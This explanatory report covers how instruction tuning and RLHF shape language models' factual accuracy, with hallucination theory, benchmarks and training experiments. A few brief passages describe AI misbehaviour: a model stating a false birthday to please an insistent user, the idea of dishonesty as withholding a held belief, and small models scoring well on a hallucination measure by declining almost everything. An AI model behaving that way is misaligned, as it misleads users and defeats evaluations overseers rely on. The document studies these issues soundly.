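# Instruction tuning and RLHF for factual, verifiable answers from language models

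## The two training methods, and what makes an answer factual or verifiable

Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are two ways to further train a language model that has already learned to predict text. In instruction tuning, which many papers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In RLHF, it learns to produce answers that score well with a second model, which is trained on people's judgements to predict which answers they prefer. Developers use both methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Both also affect how many falsehoods the assistant states, what evidence it offers and how readily it says it doesn't know.

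Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the open model DeepSeek-V3 on an obscure fact, the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI. They told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn.

### From predicting text to answering questions

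A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that come next in a large body of text. The result is a base model. To generate text, software draws a token from the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and repeats.

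A base model continues text, and an answer is only one possible continuation. It may follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions about capitals. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two models' outputs for the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Both models correctly named George W. Bush. The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, then continued with the governor of Florida and fragments of what look like web pages. The full output of Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, was two sentences giving his name and dates in office.

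A base model given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" will almost certainly continue with a date, because dates follow such words in its training text. If that text never gave Kalai's birthday, the model spreads probability over many days of the year, and random sampling determines which one it outputs.

Tuning starts with demonstrations, which are example answers written by people or other models. The training objective is still next-token prediction, but it normally counts only the tokens of the answer. For the birthday, a demonstration might read "I don't know when he was born", which pushes the model towards declining questions of this sort. If the demonstration gives the date instead, it pushes the model towards supplying one, whether or not the model learned anything about the date in pretraining.

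Next, an annotator compares two answers to the same prompt, such as "15 June" and "I don't know" for a question about someone's birthday, and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which usually starts as a copy of the instruction-tuned model and gives any answer a single score. The reward model learns which features of answers people prefer, but it does not look up facts to check the answers.

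In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model, now called the policy, writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A KL penalty limits how far the policy's probabilities move from those of the model it started from. If the reward model scores a specific date above "I don't know", the policy will learn to give specific dates.

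According to Lambert, instruction tuning updates the model token by token towards one fixed text, while RLHF scores a whole response and can also push the model away from bad ones. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the model that made this recipe standard in 2022, with only about 10,000 demonstrations, comparisons on 33,000 prompts and reinforcement learning on another 31,000. Recipes in 2026 still rely on demonstrations and rewards, but they are much larger and have more stages. Many include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which scores an answer by checking it, for instance in mathematics, rather than by predicting preference. Some train several specialist models and then distil them into one.

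### True, supported, checkable, honest

People who want "factual" answers may want any of four things. A statement is true if it matches the world. It is supported if a given source backs it up. It is checkable if it comes with enough information, such as a link, a quotation or a worked calculation, for the reader to compare it to evidence with reasonable effort. It is honest if it matches what the model internally represents as true.

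These come apart easily. Imagine a minor painter whose birthday is 12 October, and a gallery's web page that wrongly gives 2 October.

| Answer | True | Supported by the page | Checkable | Honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "12 October", a lucky draw from a model with no settled date | Yes | No | No | Undefined |
| "2 October", with a link to the page; the model gives this date consistently | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
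| "12 October", with a link to the page; the model gives this date consistently | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "3 October", to please a user who insists on it; the model otherwise gives 12 October | No | No | No | No |

The third answer is awkward in practice because it is correct but its citation is worthless. A reader who follows the link will at least discover the bad citation.

The distinction between true and honest comes from *Truthful AI* (2021), which recommends holding systems to the standard of truth rather than honesty. One reason is that this avoids having to settle what it means for a machine to believe something. The other is that a system rewarded for stating a falsehood, but required to pass an honesty check, has an incentive to come to believe the falsehood. Since no system can be right about everything, the proposed rule forbids only statements that current systems could have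 recognised as unacceptably likely to be false.

Honesty still matters for diagnosing false answers. *Representation Engineering* (2023) divides them into capability failures, where the model faithfully expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where it does not express the belief it has. More knowledge helps with capability failures but may not help with dishonesty. Telling them apart requires a working definition of belief, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes the general point that honesty has no operational meaning where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, defines a model's belief as the answer it gives to a factual question when nothing in the prompt pressures it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions are consistent. By that definition, DeepSeek-V3 had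 no belief about Kalai's birthday, since it gave three different dates, and its answers are better described as a failure to express uncertainty than as lies.

The common term for such errors, "hallucination", covers more than one of these kinds of error. Here it means a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the source the model received.

How easily an answer can be verified also depends on where its information comes from. In closed-book answering, the model relies only on its parameters, while in open-book answering the prompt also contains text that a user pasted in or a search engine retrieved. Open-book answers are much easier to verify because a person or a program can compare the answer with the passage. A closed-book answer has no such passage, and a reference that the model produces from memory may be invented.

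A model can answer wrongly even when it has the source. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", a question that contains all the information needed to answer it. In ten trials, the model answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct answer, 1. The usual explanation is that models process tokens such as "EEP" rather than single letters. Search reduces errors but does not eliminate them, because sometimes it finds nothing useful and the model guesses.

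### Why error-free text still produces errors

Falsehoods in web text contribute to closed-book errors, but Kalai and colleagues show that a base model will err even if every sentence it learned from was true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) published a revised version of the argument in *Nature*, titled *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary, compares learning facts to learning from photographs. With enough labelled photographs, software can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of them will let it learn to tell a pet's birthday, because nothing in the picture indicates the date. Similarly, spelling errors disappear as language models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, but rare, arbitrary facts can't be predicted from patterns.

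The formal argument begins by comparing two tasks, generating valid statements and recognising them. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Now set a quiz in which half the items come from the error-free training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can serve as a quiz-taker: mark a statement "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

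generation error rate ≥ 2 × quiz error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total the training distribution gives them. It is a weak measure of miscalibration, which in general is a mismatch between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, simply rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its predictions.

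In outline, the proof considers two kinds of mistake. If the model puts a false statement above the threshold, it adds 1/(2|E|) to the quiz error rate, because random errors make up half the quiz. But the model also generates that statement with probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. If the model instead puts true statements below the threshold, a small δ means that it must give the region below the threshold about as much total probability as the training distribution does. The true statements there can receive very little of that probability, at most |V|/|E|, so the rest goes to errors.

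One example is a person whose birthday the training text never mentions. Leaving aside "I don't know", there is one right date and there are 364 wrong ones. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each date 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the model marks everything "error" and gets half the quiz wrong. The formula then puts its generation error rate at at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. This matches a direct count, since a blind guess is wrong 364 times in 365.

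The Good–Turing estimate, a statistical tool that goes back to Alan Turing, gives a way to predict how often such people come up. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings so far are of species seen exactly once, about a fifth of future sightings should be of new species. In the same way, the share of training statements whose subject appears exactly once estimates how often the model will face a subject that was not in its training data. This share indicates how much the model has not seen, so the facts seen once are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

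Kalai and colleagues put the result simply: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. The full theorem subtracts some corrections:

error rate ≥ share seen once − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Suppose the N training examples are 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. With 364 wrong dates per person and perfect calibration, the floor is 20% − 0.5% − 1.5%, or about 18%. With only 10,000 statements, the third term rises to 90% and the bound guarantees nothing, so the result is useful only for very large training sets. A companion theorem shows that some calibrated model would do no worse than about 20.1% in the larger case, so the floor is close to the best such a model can achieve. The percentages refer to questions that arise as often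 as their subjects do in the training text, not to shares of all people alive.

Country capitals, by contrast, recur so often in training text that almost none appears just once. The lower bound on the error rate therefore drops to zero, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

Three of the argument's assumptions favor the model: the training text contains no errors, each fact can be written in only one way, and questions follow the same distribution as the training text. Relaxing any of them should raise the error rate. The argument relies most on the assumption that facts are arbitrary, with each answer random and independent of every other, so that no pattern helps. This is nearly true of birthdays but quite wrong for arithmetic. An earlier version of the theory, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, also assumed one fact per document and acknowledged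 that its bounds might fail for documents with several. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) object to another of the earlier theory's premises, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. In science, some untested claims are much more likely to be true than others. When they trained models on materials data with more facts that appeared only once, the models recovered more correct chemical formulas that were absent from training.

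Controlled tests show the predicted relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) built simple word-pair models from film records and varied the share of records that appeared only once. As that share rose from 0% to 100%, the rate of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. The rate stayed below the share because miscalibration also rose, as the formula allows. The effect ran in the same direction when they fine-tuned small transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made one of these models overconfident about what it had seen and cut its false statements by roughly 40%. In the GPT-2 models, the same late repetition increased false statements. These tests used small models and neatly structured facts, so they support the mechanism but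 don't measure its size in a frontier system.

The argument also doesn't cover every error. Books and articles get mentioned in many places, so few references should appear only once in the training data, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suspect that these errors come from the other main source, a model that represents the material poorly, as with the letter counting.

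Kalai and colleagues' conclusion is also narrower than the popular claim that hallucination is inevitable, because it says errors are unavoidable only for a model that must imitate the distribution of text. A database of questions and answers that returned "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, but it would imitate its training text poorly and so be badly calibrated in the theorem's terms. Developers drop the requirement to imitate text when they tune a model. Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after tuning because tests give no credit for "I don't know".

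### What tuning can change

Lambert describes tuning as mostly elicitation, which draws out potential set largely by the base model. The Allen Institute for AI raised the average benchmark score of its small OLMoE model from 35 to 48 by changing little except the tuning. Lambert adds that this description fits light tuning methods better than the compute-heavy reinforcement learning behind frontier models, which can build long chains of reasoning.

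Many factual errors do not come from missing knowledge, so training has plenty of existing knowledge to draw out. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave models from four companies a description that could fit either of two scientists, plus one fact that ruled out one of them. With search switched off, error rates in the hardest format ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Many of the errors came from models that answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately.

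Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked instead at the probabilities at the moment a model begins its answer. In one case, the right answer, Saint Basil's Cathedral, had about half the probability, but this was split among "Saint", "St" and "C", so the model chose a wrong answer beginning "Mos", which had 31%. Across nine tuned models, between 16% and 47% of wrong answers came with at least a fifth of the probability on a correct first token. These figures somewhat overstate how often the models knew the answer, because in about four-fifths of these cases the model started with a correct token and still gave a wrong answer. For example, one answer began with "Adam" but continued to Adam Levine instead of Adam Smith, and a shared first name is weak evidence of knowing the answer. Counting only those cases where the first token was already wrong gives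 a stricter figure of 3% to 10% of all errors.

Their comparison of base and tuned models bears on how models express what they have learned. In those stricter cases, the probability on the wrong first token stayed near 30% in base models of every size, but in tuned Qwen models it rose with size from 31% to 57%. So tuning made the larger models put more probability on their choices, including wrong ones. Yeom and colleagues attribute this increase to instruction tuning, but the Llama models in the sample also went through RLHF, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

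Tuning can therefore change which knowledge a model uses, how firmly it states an answer and whether it answers at all. It is a poor way to add new facts, because a few thousand demonstrations cannot cover everyone's birthday, and each one that supplies a date absent from the model's earlier training data also trains it to produce dates without grounds. Reinforcement learning has a different limit: it can only strengthen answers that the policy produces. If all dates are equally likely, Kalai's true birthday turns up about once in 365 tries, and a reward model with no record of the date cannot distinguish that answer from the other 364.

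## Measuring whether training has made answers more factual

Developers have to decide how to count errors before they train a model to be more factual, because different ways of counting can rank the same two models in opposite orders. The choice also affects how the model turns out, since developers train towards what they measure and sometimes use the measure directly as a reward.

### Right, wrong and unanswered

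For questions with a short answer, such as a birthday, a grader compares the model's answer with a known one and marks it right, wrong or abstained. Three figures follow from these counts:

accuracy = right ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = wrong ÷ (all questions − right)

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions

Suppose two models each take a test of 100 questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
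|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 45 | 5 | 50% | 90% | 5 |
| Model B | 45 | 15 | 40 | 45% | 27% | 30 |

Model A has higher accuracy because it guesses at nearly every question and some of the guesses are correct. Model B gives five fewer right answers but 30 fewer wrong ones. B is right on 75% of the questions it answers, compared with 53% for A.

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model either gets wrong or declines. It is easy to confuse with the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, which is 45% for A and 15% for B. Because the hallucination rate leaves out right answers, a model that declines every question has a rate of zero. A model with 80 right answers, 16 wrong answers and 4 abstentions has a rate of 80%, three times B's, although it makes only one more error than B and gets 35 more questions right.

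The net score handles both of these cases better, but it rests on the value judgement that one wrong answer cancels one right answer. A guess with probability p of being right changes the score by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, so guessing raises the expected score whenever p is above 50%. That threshold may be too strict for a pub quiz and is surely too lenient for drug doses. If each wrong answer subtracts three points, guessing raises the expected score only when p is above 75%, and the two models score −85 and 0. The same kind of penalty can be used as a training incentive.

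### Calibration error

An abstention reveals little about a model's confidence beyond the fact that it declined. A finer test collects a confidence figure with every answer. To compute calibration error, an evaluator sorts the answers by stated confidence, finds the share that are right in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

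| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 9 | 45% | 5 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 10 points |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 20 points |

The calibration error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 14 points. This model is overconfident at every confidence level, and the gap is largest where its confidence is highest.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help readers judge which answers to trust. The model in the table was right 62 times in 100, so its error would have been zero if it had attached "62%" to every answer. The measured error also depends on how wide the confidence groups are, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out. Evaluators also need to report whether they took the confidence figure from the model's words or from its token probabilities, because the two can differ.

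### Checking long answers claim by claim

Most long answers mix true and false statements, so a single grade for the whole answer loses most of the information. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna et al., 2023) introduced the approach that most later measures follow. An evaluator, usually a program built on a language model, splits the answer into atomic claims, each containing one piece of information. It then looks for evidence on each claim and judges whether the evidence supports it.

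Take the sentence "Adam Tauman Kalai is a computer scientist at OpenAI who was born on 3 July." It contains three atomic claims: his profession, his employer and his birthday. The first two are correct and the third is wrong, so the sentence has a precision of two-thirds. In symbols, for an answer y with a set of atomic claims A and a source of evidence C,

precision(y) = (number of claims in A that C supports) ÷ |A|

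A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts it responds to. The original test scored biographies against Wikipedia, so a true claim that Wikipedia omits would count as an error.

*OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, lists three assumptions behind this formula: whether the source supports a claim is beyond debate, the source does not contradict itself, and every claim counts equally. All three fail on real questions. For example, two web pages may give different birthdays for the same painter, and the formula counts a wrong dose in a medical answer the same as a wrong year of publication.

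Two successors from 2024 replaced Wikipedia with web search. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind built SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) for *Long-form factuality in large language models*. SAFE rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself. A language model then writes five Google queries, reading the results of each before writing the next, and decides whether the results support the claim. Song, Kim and Iyyer's *VeriScore* extracts only claims that evidence could settle, because many long answers also include advice, opinions and hypothetical examples. This avoids marking a suggestion as a false statement.

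The evidence step is a weak point. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) point out that SAFE reads only the snippets on a search results page. It may reject a true claim because the supporting passage is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous. Their own judge opens the sources, including PDFs, and stops searching when it has enough evidence. They compared both judges with two postgraduate annotators, who needed around ten hours to check just over 120 claims from ten answers about research papers. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. SAFE matched their consensus on 81.8% of claims and the new judge on 87.9%. That difference is only about seven claims, so it is suggestive at best. Even the new judge disagreed with the annotators on about one claim in eight, which could easily hide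 or create a difference of a few points between two models.

### Why precision needs a partner

Min and colleagues acknowledged that a model can raise its precision by answering fewer prompts or stating fewer facts. An answer consisting only of "He is a computer scientist" scores 100% if that is true. A model can also raise its precision by being vague, because "born in the twentieth century" is much more likely to be true than a specific date.

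Wei and colleagues added a measure of recall to deal with short answers. An evaluator picks a number K, the number of supported claims that a reader would want. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by K, capped at 100%, and the final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. In the invented example below, one answer is short and has no errors, while the other is long and has some.

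| | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1 at K = 30 | F1 at K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 4 | 4 | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Long answer | 40 | 34 | 85% | 92% | 92% |

The long answer scores much higher with K = 30, but the short one scores higher with K = 4. The choice of K sets how many errors are acceptable in exchange for more detail, and an evaluator who reports F1 without K hides that choice. The long answer also contains six false claims, which may be unacceptable however high its recall.

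F1@K counts supported claims whether or not the reader needed them, so 34 trivial but true claims are enough for full recall, and a vague claim counts as much as an exact one. A stricter option is to list in advance the facts that a good answer must contain. Fan and colleagues describe one such test, KnowMT-Bench. This measures useful detail directly, but someone has to write a list for every question.

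Older tests of both types have also become so easy that they no longer separate good models. OpenAI used FActScore and LongFact, the question set that came with SAFE, to test GPT-5 in 2025. Fan and colleagues put the GPT-5 family's error rate on LongFact at around 1% even without web search. On SimpleQA, a popular set of short questions, GPT-5 with search got 95.1% right. About 3% of that test's reference answers are probably wrong.

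### Closed-book recall in late 2026

AA-Omniscience, from the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is a harder test of short answers, which models give without search or other tools. At launch it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics across business, law, health, software, the humanities and science (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). Only three models had a net score above zero, so a program that declined every question would have come fourth. The accompanying paper, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), reported that Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81%, which works out to net scores of about 0 and −10.

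Models improved quickly on these questions, which Artificial Analysis replaced in October 2026. Before then, its leaderboard showed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with a net score of 44 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 43. Most of the gain since GPT-5 came from greater knowledge. Fable 5.1 still had a hallucination rate of 72.6%, not far below GPT-5's, but it answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, which left fewer to get wrong.

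Artificial Analysis (2026) also compared Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, which had an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%. Fable 5.1 had both higher accuracy and a higher hallucination rate. These differences work out to about 1.8 more right answers and about 1.8 more wrong answers per 100 questions, so the two models' net scores were level.

The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 questions it had published, added new ones and corrected faulty ones, so scores on the two versions are not comparable. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades the answers and can use a fourth grade for partial answers, which do not count as hallucinations.

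On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. These figures imply about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and a hallucination rate of about 57%. Two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Their accuracy can't be above about 66%, or their net scores would put them in the top three, all of which are Fable 5.2 at different settings. So when Fable 5.2 doesn't know an answer, it usually guesses, while these two Gemini models almost always decline or give a partial answer.

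LFM3-1.7B, a model with only 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest hallucination rate, at 8%. An even smaller model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate on the original questions, at 1%. Models this small know few obscure facts, so they presumably score well on this measure by declining to answer nearly every question.

Artificial Analysis combines its tests into a general Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience contributes up to 10 of 100 points and avoiding hallucination up to 5. With these weights, model A from the first example would earn 5.5 points and model B about 8.1. A model that declined every question would earn 5.

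Models of similar overall ability can differ widely in how often they guess. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (June 2026), a blog post based on Artificial Analysis' charts, noted that GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were four points apart on the Intelligence Index but had hallucination rates of 28% and 86%. The post attributes this to size, arguing that very large models never learned to say "I don't know". But its own figures count against that explanation, because they give Fable 5, which it calls one of the biggest models in the world, a hallucination rate of 48%. Artificial Analysis published a higher rate for Fable 5 in September, 63.6%, but this is still well below GPT-5.5's.

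### Long answers with citations

HalluHard tests long answers in a conversation, which is closer to everyday use. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each prompt includes an instruction for the model under test to cite a source for every factual claim.

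Fan and colleagues then take up to five claims from each answer and check whether the cited reference exists and whether its text supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. Programming answers rarely cite anything, so the judge checks the whole answer for packages or functions that don't exist.

HalluHard's hallucination rate differs from the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience. HalluHard divides by all the claims it checks, including correct ones, and it measures support rather than truth, so a true claim with the wrong citation fails. Sampling a fixed number of claims keeps long answers from dominating the average, but it gives no credit for detail, and a model could still do well by making vague claims.

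The results are from February 2026 and cover models that newer ones have since replaced, so they are better evidence about types of error than about current error rates. The averages below cover all four subjects, and the other figures cover only research questions.

| | GPT-5.2 with reasoning | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no search | 53.8% | 60.0% |
| Average, with search | 38.2% | 30.2% |
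| Bad reference, no search | 28.1% | 38.6% |
| Bad reference, with search | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Source does not support claim, no search | 73.8% | 83.9% |
| Source does not support claim, with search | 51.6% | 29.5% |

Search nearly eliminated invented references. It was much less effective at reducing claims that go beyond what a real source says, which a reader can catch only by opening the source. Search also reversed the ranking of the two models. Fan and colleagues suspect that differences in the sources the models used contributed to this. GPT-5.2 retrieved more research papers, often as PDFs that it could not open, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. If so, part of the difference between the models comes from the search tools rather than from how either company trained its model.

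Without search, average hallucination rates ranged from 53.8% to 85.1%, and larger models in the same family did better. Writing out reasoning before answering helped some models but not others. It cut GPT-5.2's average from 58.8% to 53.8%, while DeepSeek's model scored 75.8% without it and 76.8% with it. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the conversation. Hallucination rates tended to rise from turn to turn on the three subjects with citations but fell in programming, perhaps because the questions became narrower.

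In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked short questions about invented paintings and papers and about real but obscure ones. Models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items and to hallucinate about the obscure ones. A test of abstention that uses only made-up names will therefore make a model look more cautious than it is.

### What a controlled comparison needs

None of these scores can show which training step made a model more or less factual. When a company releases a new model, it may have changed the pretraining text, the model's size, the demonstrations, the reward model and the amount of reinforcement learning at once, and it rarely publishes the details. The blog post's argument about size fails for the same reason, because GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from different companies and differ in far more than size.

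A published score may combine answers from more than one model. When Anthropic's safety filters flag a request, its service sometimes passes the request to an older model, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions put to Fable 5.

To isolate the effect of RLHF, researchers need to save a copy of the model after instruction tuning and compare it with the same model after RLHF. To compare two reward models, they should start both reinforcement learning runs from the same instruction-tuned copy and change only the reward model. Training involves random choices, so they also need to repeat each run to avoid mistaking a lucky result for a better method.

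Both copies need the same prompts, settings, tools and judge. Prompt wording matters especially for abstention, because a sentence such as "answer only if you are sure" can change how often a model declines to answer, even without training. A base model may not treat the prompt as a question, so researchers usually show it a few worked examples first. They should then give the tuned copies the same examples.

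The researcher should also report how long the answers are, because the hallucination rate can barely change while the numbers of hallucinated and supported claims both rise. HalluHard has an example, although it involves a setting rather than a training step. On legal questions, raising Claude Opus 4.5's reasoning effort from low to high reduced its hallucination rate from 46.2% to 44.8% but increased the number of claims to check from 1,184 to 1,454. The number of hallucinated claims in the sample therefore rose from about 547 to about 651, and the number of supported ones from about 637 to about 803. The true increases may be larger, because the evaluation took no more than five claims from any answer.

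RLHF can lengthen answers in the same way. Evaluators can detect this by reporting the number of supported and unsupported claims per answer alongside precision. They can also ask both copies of the model for answers of a fixed length, though this tests slightly different behavior from what users will see.

Researchers should also check whether a small difference could be due to chance. Artificial Analysis runs each of the 3,000 AA-Omniscience questions once, so a net score like Fable 5.2's has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Fable 5.2's two-point lead over the same model at the next-highest effort setting may therefore be partly luck. When two copies of a model answer the same questions, researchers can run a more sensitive test by looking only at the questions where the results differ. For long answers, they should also check a sample of claims from each copy by hand, in case training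 changed the style in a way that makes the automatic judge more lenient.

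## Choosing demonstrations the model can learn from without inventing facts

Developers who want a more factual model need to consider both whether the demonstrations are true and what the base model already knows. Tuning the model to state a fact it did not learn in pretraining can make it less accurate about other facts.

### What instruction tuning optimises

For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁…yₙ, instruction tuning changes the model's parameters to reduce this loss:

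loss = −log p(y₁ | x) − log p(y₂ | x, y₁) − … − log p(yₙ | x, y₁…yₙ₋₁)

Each term is close to zero if the model gives the demonstration's next token a high probability, and large if the probability is low. The formula does not depend on whether the answer is true.

Suppose a demonstration states someone's birthday and, for simplicity, that the date is a single token. If the model gives that date a probability of 90%, its loss term is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1. If the model has never seen the birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the loss term is ln 365, or about 5.9. Each training step pushes on the date's score in proportion to one minus its probability, so the push is about ten times as strong for the unknown date. Because the model gives all 365 dates the same probability in that case, a wrong date in the demonstration would get the same push as the right one.

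Training can reduce this loss in two ways. The model can store the date, which helps with no other question. Or it can put more probability on dates in general whenever someone asks for a birthday, which reduces the loss on every demonstration of this kind. The second change also makes the model guess confidently when asked about people whose birthdays it never learned.

### How a true answer can teach guessing

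In a 2023 talk that The Decoder summarised, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman described the base model's knowledge as a graph of facts, and tuning as learning a function that reads from the graph. A demonstration that gives "sci-fi" as the genre of Star Wars teaches the model to read out a fact in the graph. A demonstration that names *Solo* as the spin-off about Han Solo does the same, provided that the film is in the graph. If it isn't, the model learns to produce a film title without reading it from the graph. Training on wrong answers can also teach the model to withhold facts that are in the graph. The people who write demonstrations usually can't tell which of these behaviours they are teaching, because they don't know what the graph contains.

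Leo Gao, an AI safety researcher, had published an earlier version in *behavior cloning is miscalibrated* (2021). Behavior cloning is another name for training on demonstrations. Gao considers a demonstrator who has some information h that the model lacks. The closest the model can come to imitating this person is to average over everything that h might be:

P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h)

Sampling from this distribution amounts to guessing a value of h and then acting as if it were known. A model that copies an expert who answers without hesitation will therefore guess without hesitation. The expert rarely needs to ask for more information, so the model rarely asks either, although it needs to more often. The mismatch can also involve skill. A model that is worse at mental arithmetic than its demonstrator will use a calculator too rarely.

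Schulman proposed including demonstrations that express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, so that the model learns these behaviors. Reinforcement learning would then teach it when to use them. Gao also expected reinforcement learning to favor calibrated models, because an overconfident one receives less reward, but warned that a flawed reward function would introduce its own errors.

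### Sorting facts by what the model knew

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the argument on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They used short questions built from the Wikidata database, such as where a place is or who someone married. To find out what the model knew, they asked each question ten times, each time with a different set of four worked examples in the prompt. For each prompt they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, giving 170 answers per fact. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

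| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Right for all ten prompts | Not used | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Right for some prompts | Not used | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

Next they built training sets, each with 6,142 questions and their correct answers, and varied the share of Unknown facts from none to all. The people, places and works in the test questions did not appear in the training sets, so training could not supply the answers. If one tuned model scored lower than another, it was failing on questions the base model had the knowledge to answer.

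Models trained on sets with more Unknown facts were less accurate, and the gap grew with longer training. To check whether this was simply because those sets contained fewer known facts, Gekhman and colleagues deleted the Unknown examples from each set and trained on the rest. Deleting them made almost no difference with early stopping, which ends training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaks, in this case after 5 to 10 passes through the data. After 50 passes, by which time the model had memorised every example, accuracy was much lower when the Unknown facts had been left in.

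The model learned the Unknown facts much more slowly than the others. At the early-stopping point, it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the Unknown ones, which had therefore had little chance to do harm. A linear formula fits the accuracy, in percent, over the course of training:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

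Learning Unknown examples that make up a tenth of the training set lowers accuracy by about 0.8 points. The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy, but its predictions are approximate. It predicts 36.4% for a fully memorised set that was half known and half Unknown, and the measured figure was 38.8%. On seven types of question that were absent from training, the coefficients were 3.2 for known examples and −3.0 for Unknown ones. Learning unfamiliar facts of one type, such as where places are, therefore also made the model worse at answering other types of question, such as who founded a company.

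Gekhman and colleagues also trained on each category separately.

| Training examples | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy after 50 passes | Accuracy on HighlyKnown questions after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown only | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown only | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |
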